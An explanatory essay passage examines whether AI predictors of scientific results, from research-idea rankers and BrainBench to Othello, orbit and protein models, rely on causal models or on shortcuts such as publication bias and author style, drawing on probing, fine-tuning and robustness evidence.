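The untrained model, GPT-4.1, may have had some skill despite scoring only 51%, because the scoring was strict. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one with consistent but baseless preferences would score 50%. If GPT-4.1 had been consistent on 70% of the pairs, for example, a score of 51% would mean that it was right about 73% of those. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through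 Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses the same scoring, which explains why some of its models scored well below 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each of 45 difficult pairs was judged by five of them. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system probably has some skill on these pairs. The evidence that it beats good experts is weaker. The researchers who did best on each topic got 27 right, though this comparison favours the humans because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones after seeing their scores.

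### The tests for shortcuts, and the one that is missing

Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper, because two papers rarely test their methods under identical conditions. As a result, many pairs probably compare a paper's own method with a baseline, and researchers seldom publish a method that lost to the baseline.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines. In a literature like this, anyone who can tell which method is the paper's own can pick the reported winner more than nine times out of ten.

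Wen and colleagues did look for shortcuts:

- For recency, they separated the pairs in which the newer idea won from those in which the older one won. Accuracy was similar in both groups.
- For length, they did the same with longer and shorter descriptions, and found a slight preference for the longer ones.
- For reputation, they added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the *losing* ideas. The system's accuracy held up.

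A language model then proposed 500 features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, such as heavier mathematics or a narrower application, and 289 of them were tested. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when a feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the losing one. The drop is noticeable, but the system was still right on most of the pairs where the feature would have misled it. Some features may be good reasons to prefer an idea, as when a method designed for one task does better on that task.

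None of these tests compares accuracy on pairs that include the paper's own method with accuracy on pairs of two baselines. The recency test comes closest, because the paper's own method is usually the newer one. A system that always chose the paper's own method should have done badly when the older idea won, so the recency result is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut.

The 289 automatic tests are good at finding moderate biases but can't detect the strongest ones, because Wen and colleagues discarded any feature that pointed to the winner in more than 75% of pairs or in fewer than 25%. If the paper's own method won 90% of the time, a feature that accurately picked it out would have been discarded untested.

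Wen and colleagues also argue that their data contain no trivial shortcuts, because the same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. But that model could rarely use one possible shortcut, which is to choose whichever idea is unfamiliar. GPT-4.1 could learn to do this because it has probably read about many of the baselines. GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge ends in September 2021, so both ideas would often be unfamiliar to it. Its small improvement is therefore to be expected whether GPT-4.1 learned to judge methods or to recognise new ones.

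The best check is a set of ideas that nobody had selected for success. In an earlier study, researchers had spent about 100 hours on each of 35 ideas, half from an AI agent and half from human experts, and none of the results had been published. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties. The system picked the winner in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Always picking the new idea should work much less well on this set, so the result suggests that the system does more than favor new ideas. But random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence. The drop from 77% is what one would expect if selection had inflated the main score, but it could also come from the small sample or from the subject, since all the ideas were about how to word instructions to language models.

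Wen and colleagues say themselves that they can't rule out spurious features.

### Bare outcomes taught more than reasons

The 77% came from training on only a label for the winner of each pair. Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering. They had the model generate several explanations for each training pair, threw away those that ended in the wrong answer, and trained it on the rest. It then scored about 48%, slightly worse than with no training.

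They suspect that the explanations were poor. A model that is right about half the time will often reach the correct answer by a bad argument, and the filter doesn't remove those arguments. Training on outcomes lets the model learn anything correlated with winning, even if no one would offer it as a reason. That could be a subtle fact about which methods work or a habit of the people who publish them. The contrast shows that the useful information wasn't in the explanations, but it doesn't show what that information was.

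The 2026 study on comparing ideas gives some evidence of one such habit. Its pairs of ideas came from public leaderboards, which rank methods from many papers on the same benchmark. On the 91 easiest test pairs, where the two scores were furthest apart, all but one of the trained models were strongly biased towards the newer idea. The team suggests this is because newer ideas are often stronger and the easy pairs contained too few exceptions. One of the models sometimes justified its choice by writing that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions included no dates.

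When predicting which of two ideas scores higher on a leaderboard, it is sensible to guess the newer one. Recency is a cue that correlates with better performance, but being new doesn't make a method work better. Similarly, someone who knows that running records improve over time could usually tell from the dates alone which of two old records was faster, without knowing anything else about running.

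### Recognising the chemist

People also leave traces in what they choose to study. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, asked whether a computer could predict what a molecule does from signs of who designed it. The title refers to a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues to stop tapping.

The researchers used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and test results taken largely from published papers. Their first program predicted from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. Its top prediction was right 27% of the time, and the correct author was among its top five 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a program that used only how often each author appears.

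A second program received those guesses, in the form of a probability for each author, plus the identity of a protein. It had to predict whether the molecule would act on that protein, and it never saw the structure. These are the results for programs of the same type with different information:

| Information about the molecule, besides the protein | How often the program ranked an active molecule above an inactive one |
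| --- | --- |
| Molecular weight | 51.7% |
| Likely authors | 65.2% |
| Structure | 65.6% |
| Likely authors and structure | 65.8% |

The last three rows differ by far less than repeated runs vary, so knowing the likely authors was about as useful as knowing the structure itself.

This works because chemists specialise. A chemist who has spent years designing molecules to block one protein will mostly publish molecules that block it. A program that recognises the chemist's style in a molecule, and has learned which protein that chemist works on, can predict that the molecule is active without modelling how it fits the protein.

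The result is less dramatic than it first appears, for two reasons. The program given the structure was simple and not very good, and a better one might learn chemistry that can't be inferred from a list of authors. Also, the first program computed the author probabilities from the structure, so they contain a lot of structural information. When Blevins and Quigley tried to recover individual structural features from the probabilities, they usually could. The second program may therefore have received some real chemical information, which giving it the names printed on the paper instead of the guesses would prevent. Blevins and Quigley instead recommend testing programs on molecules from authors who don't appear in the training data.

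BrainBench abstracts don't name their authors, but a model might identify a laboratory from a rare technique, a favourite brain region and a few turns of phrase. Laboratories often report results that agree with their earlier ones, so recognising the laboratory could help the model predict the result. The famous-names test on AI ideas wouldn't detect this kind of recognition, because adding a name to a description leaves its style and content unchanged. Researchers could check for it by training a small model on neuroscience papers, as Luo and colleagues did, but leaving out all papers by the laboratories whose abstracts appear in BrainBench.

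### Null results and forecasts from plans

Registered reports would be the cleanest test of the publishing and framing cues together, because researchers write the introduction before they know the result, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result is. No published study seems to have tested language models on registered reports, or to have scored forecasts of null results separately in a test like BrainBench.

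BrainBench provides little evidence about how well models predict null results. Luo and colleagues told GPT-4 that changing non-significant findings was one of its common mistakes, and that it should alter a study's main results instead. That instruction makes sense for a test with clear answers, but it steers the items towards studies that found an effect. Lee proposes a more direct test, in which models would see the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each one's chance of success. Lee expects them to be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but hasn't run the experiment.

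Language models show some signs of such optimism in related tasks. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research questions behind recent preprints and asked them for hypotheses. Only 0.8% of the papers had a null hypothesis, one predicting that an expected effect would be absent, and every model proposed null hypotheses much less often than that. For 90.6% of the papers that did have one, no model proposed one. A likely cause is that the scientific literature contains few null results. The training that makes chatbots agreeable doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because models without it didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses. However, a model that is bad at suggesting hypotheses could still be good at forecasting results.

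Other researchers have asked language models to answer surveys as if they were the participants in an experiment. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a large test by Hewitt and colleagues, in which the effects GPT-4 produced correlated 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which is good evidence that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on journals having selected the results.

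But a correlation doesn't show whether a model predicts too many effects or effects that are too large. If every effect GPT-4 predicted were twice as large, the correlation would stay the same. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which simulated participants often produced larger effects than real people, and significant differences where the original studies had found none. So a model might rank experiments well and still be bad at predicting whether a particular one will find an effect.

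The closest thing to a test on registered reports comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had filed publicly before their experiments and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The test had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them on randomised experiments. The results first appeared in 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the models couldn't search the web, so introductions written in hindsight couldn't have helped them.

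Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the outcome varies between people, and scored the forecasts by their average squared error. These are the scores for the 21 most recent papers:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

The middle row shows roughly how much a forecaster could gain by knowing only that studies in this literature tend to find an effect. Compared with always predicting no effect, this knowledge reduces error by 13%, while GPT-6 Astra reduces it by 47%. This knowledge could therefore account for a little over a quarter of the model's improvement, and the rest must come from something in the individual plans.

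A model could still be relying on a cue in the research plan, which usually reveals what the researchers expect to happen. They have often spent months thinking about it, so a model could do well by predicting the same result. Some plans also included results from small pilot studies, but Vivalt found similar accuracy after removing the papers that reported them.

Selection is also still a problem, because an experiment could enter the sample only if its results had become public, and filing a plan in advance doesn't oblige researchers to publish. If researchers left their null results unpublished, the models never had to forecast them. Repeating Vivalt's test with registered reports would remove most of this problem, provided the reports came out after the models' training ended.

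## Do accurate predictors contain a model of the causes?

Removing parts of an abstract or a research plan shows which text a forecast depends on, but a predictor that tallies similar studies and one that models the causes can depend on the same text. Researchers can tell them apart by examining what a trained network computes, or by testing what it learns most easily from a few new examples. Most of this work is on board games, planetary orbits and proteins, where people already know much of what the right model would contain.

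### What a linear probe measures

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to estimate some quantity from those numbers. To find out whether a network tracks the position of a planet, for example, they record its activations for thousands of orbits along with the true positions, fit a formula to some of the cases and test it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

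estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and the researchers fit the w's and b. They keep the formula simple because a powerful probe could calculate the answer itself, such as the board position from a list of chess moves, without using the network. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average.

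A high score means little if the quantity was easy to get from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6*, rechecked a well-known finding that the model Llama 2 represents where places are. A program that only counted short runs of letters in the place names reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, presumably because names from the same region look alike. Garg therefore measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

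U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the simple program's score, and the ceiling is the best score possible with the full input. The Llama 2 probes scored 63% to 77% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so the finding mostly holds. It does not hold for places within New York City, where the floor was 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36.

A network may also contain a quantity without using it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six language models of different sizes at eight points in their training. Linear probes could read the chosen variable almost perfectly from the first point onwards. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of an equally large push in a random direction. The effects did not detectably differ in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four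 others the push made the answers worse, and in one it made them better. Each push was a simple addition at one place in the network, so the models may have used the variable in some other form. But the probe scores alone could not have shown that these pushes would have so little effect.

### A board that the network uses

The Othello network that Freeborn cites is the classic case in which researchers showed that a network uses its internal model as well as containing one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Every move in Othello flips the opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own, but the lists of moves leave out which discs changed colour. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained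 only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, with an error rate of 0.02%.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe that classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. Earlier linear probes had classified squares as black, white or empty, and the network's code for a black disc reverses every turn. They were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than probes of an untrained network, so they seemed to show that the network had no representation of the board. Recovering the board as black, white and empty squares required a slightly more complex probe.

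When Li and colleagues edited one square of this internal board, the network's predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, judged by what would be legal on the edited board. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 by the same standard. Edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network wasn't just recalling which moves usually follow a familiar position. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single list of numbers to the network's activations.

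Training only on sequences can therefore produce a working model of the system that generates them. However, in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board is correct. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because its rules are exact and researchers can generate as many games as they need.

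### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The edits show that the network uses the board for the task it learned. A scientist's causal model is useful well beyond the task that first suggested it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which allowed very accurate predictions without explaining them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and the planet,

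F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same step. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded each one as a sequence of positions at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On solar systems that weren't in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

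The team then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the force on each planet. They used the orbits of our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples, because the force is a simple function of them. The network predicted the forces poorly, while a basic program given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples.

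In a larger version, the network learned the size of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems, plus two known values from each of the 1,000 systems used for testing. The two values make the test fair because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could calculate the force from the path alone. Once one value is known, the others depend only on distance. The researchers then had a program search for the short formula that best matched the network's forces in five samples.

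| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. When the basic program supplied the forces, the same search found Newton's law every time.

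The results are good evidence that the network's forces don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence for this is weak. All five samples were random draws from one network's predictions, and if no short formula fits those predictions well, the search will tend to return a different bad formula each time.

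The team trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got nearly the same result, so the failure didn't depend on suns being so much heavier than planets. The best formula for that network was m₁/e^r, which is still wrong, though it correctly gets smaller with distance.

### Same state, same answer

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on where the planets are and how they move. To test whether the network had learned the whole model, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, the kinds of rule it tends to adopt when many fit the data. A hundred examples don't determine the answer for a new case, so the network's answers to new cases show which cases it treats as alike.

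Their method needs a proposed model of the world that assigns every input to a state. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The researchers give each state an answer of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples, and record its answers for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of random answers and calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

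D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB is high if the network gives matching answers to inputs that lead to the same state. D-IB is high if it often gives different answers to inputs that lead to different states.

Suppose that a counter starts on square 1 of a line and can move left, move right or stay. Inputs A ("right") and B ("right, stay") both end on square 2. Inputs C ("right, right") and D ("right, right, stay") both end on square 3. There are four ways to assign answers to the two squares, and a learner that gets confused by "stay" might respond like this:

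| Assigned answers (square 2, square 3) | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B share a state, and so do C and D. These two pairs give eight comparisons over the four rows. The answers match in six, so R-IB is 0.75. The pairs with different states are AC, AD, BC and BD. Their answers match in 12 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

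A learner whose answers depended only on the square would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two different squares get the same random answer half the time. One that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. One that tossed a coin for each answer would match the first learner's D-IB of 0.5, but its R-IB would be only 0.5. Both measures are therefore needed to judge a learner. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

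Orbital states vary continuously, so a version of the same test compared how similar the network's answers were with how similar the states were. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

These are the scores for a line of five squares and for Othello. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. "No pretraining" means the network started from random weights and learned only from the 100 examples.

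| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time in Othello and 100% of the time on the line. Yet the transformer did poorly even on the line, where the state is just a number from 1 to 5. In Othello, training the transformer to predict moves lowered its D-IB and did not change its R-IB.

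Despite its low Othello scores, the network had learned a good deal about the board. When the researchers trained it to say which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the Othello training. But the board didn't determine how the network generalised from a hundred arbitrary examples.

The researchers also checked which boards the transformer confused. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed exactly the same moves, with a D-IB of 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for the rest. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Predicting moves only requires the distinctions that affect which moves are legal, and the networks had learned those best.

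This is compatible with the edits by Li and colleagues, who changed squares and checked for the expected change in legal moves. It also suggests that a model trained on the abstracts of scientific papers need not learn to distinguish two brain mechanisms if both would lead neuroscientists to write the same abstracts.

### Orbits for general language models

A network trained only on orbits has had no physics texts in its training, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three general models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor.

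Someone who recognises the law needs only one known value to calculate the others. In the example prompt, the value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is about 27.0 units from the sun. The planet ends up about 25.6 units away, so the last value should be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)², or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test measures whether they recognise where it applies. There were only five solar systems, and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers, which makes careless errors more likely. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

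### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original orbit network and found that its failure likely came from how it was built to receive positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn which bins were close together.

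The network learned only a rough map of the coordinates. A linear probe of its codes for the bins recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. The bins cover 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, so the typical error is about 11 times that distance, which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network can hardly apply a law that depends on 1/r² without accurate distances.

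But the network predicted positions far more precisely than this, so it must have contained finer information in a form the probe missed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might not be linear. Probes also failed to find the Othello board until someone probed for the right thing.

They found that using fewer bins improved the map, and that supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need for a map. But when a network using ordinary numbers predicted many steps ahead, it used each prediction as input for the next, and small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The team fixed this by adding random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the best settings for each method, networks that used ordinary numbers then predicted better than networks that used bins.

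Probes of the improved network still recovered Kepler's ellipse more accurately than the force. With the last 100 positions as input, the network represented the ellipse's length, width and orientation almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. The R² for the force was only about 0.9.

Liu and colleagues then cut the input to the last two positions, and the pattern reversed. The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and for the shape of the ellipse it fell to about 0.9. Physics suggests why. Over a short interval Δt,

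next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

In Newton's theory, a planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next one. An ellipse can't be fitted to only two points, so a network that predicts well from them has to calculate something very close to the force. The high probe score is therefore partly a result of the experimental set-up.

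The remedy also depended on simpler simulations, with one planet per system and suns that all pulled equally hard. In Vafa's simulations the suns had different masses, and two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly the sun pulls. The team relied on linear probes and didn't edit the activations, so they haven't shown that either network uses the information found with the probes. They didn't repeat Vafa's test of learning from a few new examples either.

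The network with the longer input predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which matters less when a network fits a curve to 100 points than when it calculates a force from two. Someone who picked the network with the better forecasts would therefore have picked the one that fits ellipses over the one that represents forces.

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity imply the same paths for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, so even perfect predictions of those paths couldn't show which one a network had learned. Neuroscience leaves much more room for this ambiguity, and BrainBench scores are much further from perfect.

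### What protein models store

Protein models bring the question closer to working science, because biologists use their predictions and nobody has a complete theory to compare them with. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 common kinds of amino acid. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in millions of these strings, and researchers can then use it to predict which parts of the folded chain touch.

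If two parts of a protein chain touch, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so the two positions vary together across related proteins. Older methods infer which parts touch by lining up many relatives of a protein and looking for such pairs. A language model needs only the protein's own sequence, so some people wondered whether it had learned the physics of folding.

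Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested this on ESM-2, a widely used model, in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They considered whether it had learned the physics, stored statistics for whole protein families, or stored statistics for pairs of short stretches, called motifs, that tend to occur together and touch.

The evidence was mostly against the physics explanation. Other researchers had already found that ESM-2 does better on proteins with many similar sequences in its training data, which shouldn't matter to a model that works from physics. Zhang and colleagues also tested predictions for 18 shortened versions of known proteins, each missing part of a folded region. One lacks two of the helices, or coiled sections, of the muscle protein myoglobin. ESMFold, a program that turns ESM-2's output into a three-dimensional shape,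 predicted that the remaining piece would have almost exactly the shape it has in the full protein. That shape leaves a patch that would normally avoid water exposed where the missing helices would have been. Such a fragment would probably not fold this way, though nobody has measured the shapes of these 18. AlphaFold 2, which does use related sequences, made the same kind of mistake.

To test whether ESM-2 recognises motifs or whole families, the team hid an entire protein except for two stretches of 11 letters that touch in the folded chain. They then revealed more letters, either next to the stretches or at random. If ESM-2 had to recognise the whole family, letters from anywhere should help about equally. But neighbouring letters were about three times as effective, and for stretches that lie close together in the chain, around 16 on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts.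 The prediction often appeared suddenly. In one starch-binding protein, the model missed a contact when 13 neighbouring letters were visible on each side but predicted it fully when 14 were.

A rough calculation supports the idea of stored pairs. Storing statistics for every pair of positions in about 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers. If each position touches only about four others, including its neighbours in the chain, 4 billion are enough, which is close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much, around 3 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues don't entirely rule out that the model also recognises whole folds, but their tests show that it doesn't need to.

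### Renamed letters and altered charges

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether protein language models work from the way positions vary together, as older methods do. They swapped the 20 amino-acid letters, using the same swaps in every sequence of a family. An older method predicts exactly the same contacts after the swaps, because the positions still vary together in the same way. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original contacts when they swapped all the letters at random, and about 65% when they swapped letters only with chemically similar ones.

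This is strong evidence that ESM-2 doesn't use the older method. It fits well with stored motifs, since a motif with its letters swapped is no longer the same motif. But it is also consistent with knowledge of physics. A chain with its amino acids replaced is a different molecule and would probably not fold into the original shape, so a model that had learned the physics should change its prediction too. Such a model would also change its prediction less when the replacements were chemically similar.

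Better evidence that folding programs model something like physics comes from their later stages. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of three such programs, including ESMFold, without changing the amino acid sequence. They found a direction in the activations that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids. In all three programs, shifting the activations for two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges could make the region fold into a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side. When they shifted both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge in ESMFold, the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart on average. Neighbouring strands are normally about 5 ångströms apart.

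Opposite charges attract and like charges repel, so the edits had the effects one would expect from the physics. The programs had encoded charge and were using it in roughly the right way. However, the edits concern the later part of the program, which developers train on known protein structures, so they don't show that ESM-2, which learns only from sequences, represents attraction and repulsion. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that this later part of ESMFold contains considerably more information about how amino acids relate to each other than ESM-2's output does.

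ESMFold thus provides both kinds of evidence. It responds sensibly to a change in charge, yet it folds a fragment of myoglobin as if the missing helices were still there. It probably contains pieces of a causal model along with a large store of statistics, and we can't tell from its accuracy on ordinary proteins which of them a given prediction depends on.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have probed a language model while it forecast the results of experiments that nobody had run. Without that most direct evidence, the examples from games, orbits and proteins can only suggest how a model makes such forecasts.

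For the mice whose hippocampus researchers silence during sleep, a better test would target a step between the silencing and the worse memory, such as the replay of the day's activity that silencing is supposed to prevent. Finding that a model represents the silencing and uses it to predict worse memory would not be enough, because a model that relied on a tally of published studies would do that too. Researchers could leave the description of the silencing in place and edit the model's activations so that a probe detects normal replay. If the forecast depends on replay, the model should now predict normal memory. Researchers could also fine-tune copies of the model on a few invented facts about replay and test whether what the copies learn carries over to other experiments that affect replay in the same way.

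Both tests require researchers to say in advance what the right causal model is. That was easy for Othello and for orbits. Neuroscientists often run an experiment because they don't yet know the mechanism, so a predictor might fail the test because the researchers proposed the wrong one.

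## Does the skill hold when conditions change?

Researchers can also test a predictor by changing the conditions and checking whether its forecasts stay accurate. They don't need to look inside the predictor or identify the right mechanism in advance. A correlation can disappear when the circumstances that produced it change, but a causal model should keep working as long as the same causes operate.

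Suppose half the mice in a large colony have a quiet hippocampus, and memory is poor in 80% of those mice and 20% of the others. Anyone with these records can predict a mouse's memory from its hippocampus and be right 80% of the time. Then researchers silence the hippocampus in every mouse. If a quiet hippocampus impairs memory, the share of mice with poor memory will rise from 50% to 80%. If stress causes both the quiet hippocampus and the poor memory, the share will stay at 50%. The records fit both explanations equally well, so a forecaster with only the records can't tell whether the share will rise.

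The pneumonia program from the 1990s had this weakness, since its low risk for asthma patients held only while hospitals gave them intensive care.

### What the theorem requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that the link between causal models and changed conditions also runs the other way. In plain words, anything that keeps making nearly the best decisions across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the system it is deciding about. Predictions count as decisions here. The theorem measures how good the decisions are by regret:

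δ = (best possible average score) − (agent's average score)

Both scores apply to the same changed conditions. When δ is small, the causal model's errors are at most roughly proportional to δ, and when δ is zero the model is exact.

The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a set amount and choosing at random between such changes. They can affect anything that influences the score, including things the agent can't see. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to judge immediately which patients are at high risk. To do this well on many such wards, the doctor must know what the treatment does to the diseases and what the diseases do to the symptoms.

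Their proof looks for the points at which the best decision switches. In a simplified version, an agent bets on whether a mouse will have a poor memory. With probability p, researchers silence its hippocampus. Otherwise they use an imaginary procedure that guarantees a good memory. If silencing leads to poor memory with probability a, the overall chance of poor memory is p × a, and the agent should bet on it when

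p × a > 1/2, or p > 1/(2a)

An ideal agent that switches its bet at p = 0.625 must be using a = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. Someone who saw only the bets could therefore work out what the agent knows about silencing the hippocampus. With enough questions of this kind, they could work out which variables affect which and how strongly, except in rare, finely balanced cases.

The theorem covers the information in the agent's decisions but not how the agent stores it. A machine like Block's, with a list of the best decision for every possible change, would also qualify, because someone could reconstruct the causal model from the list. So even perfect robustness wouldn't satisfy a philosopher who thinks understanding depends on how a system produces its answers.

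BrainBench scores fall far short of meeting the theorem's premise, which is that regret is small under every change. A model can have a high average score and still fail under some changes. If one item in ten involves unusual conditions, a model that is right on 90% of the ordinary items and 30% of the unusual ones averages 84%. The theorem also requires many changes to a single system, whereas BrainBench has one question about each of 200 experiments.

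It is also unclear what the causal model would represent, since BrainBench scores depend on authors and journals as well as on brains. A model that stayed accurate under every change would have to represent how brains, authors and journals together produce an abstract. Richens and Everitt add that some changes don't fit naturally into their framework, such as a new bias in which cases get selected. A change in which results journals publish would be this kind of change.

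The premise is extreme, but Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that succeeds under a narrower range of changes would still have learned part of the causal model.

### Can a model learn causes from text?

Some researchers think that language models can't learn causal models at all, because they learn from records that others made. The argument starts from the theorem that, without further assumptions, observations alone almost never determine what an intervention would do. The mouse colony is an example.

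Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, conclude that language models "cannot be causal". They argue that the models often answer causal questions correctly because text already states causal facts. A person could discover that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the figures, or could read it in an encyclopedia. A language model trained on the encyclopedia can repeat the fact without any analysis. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training data and training rewarded the model for repeating it.

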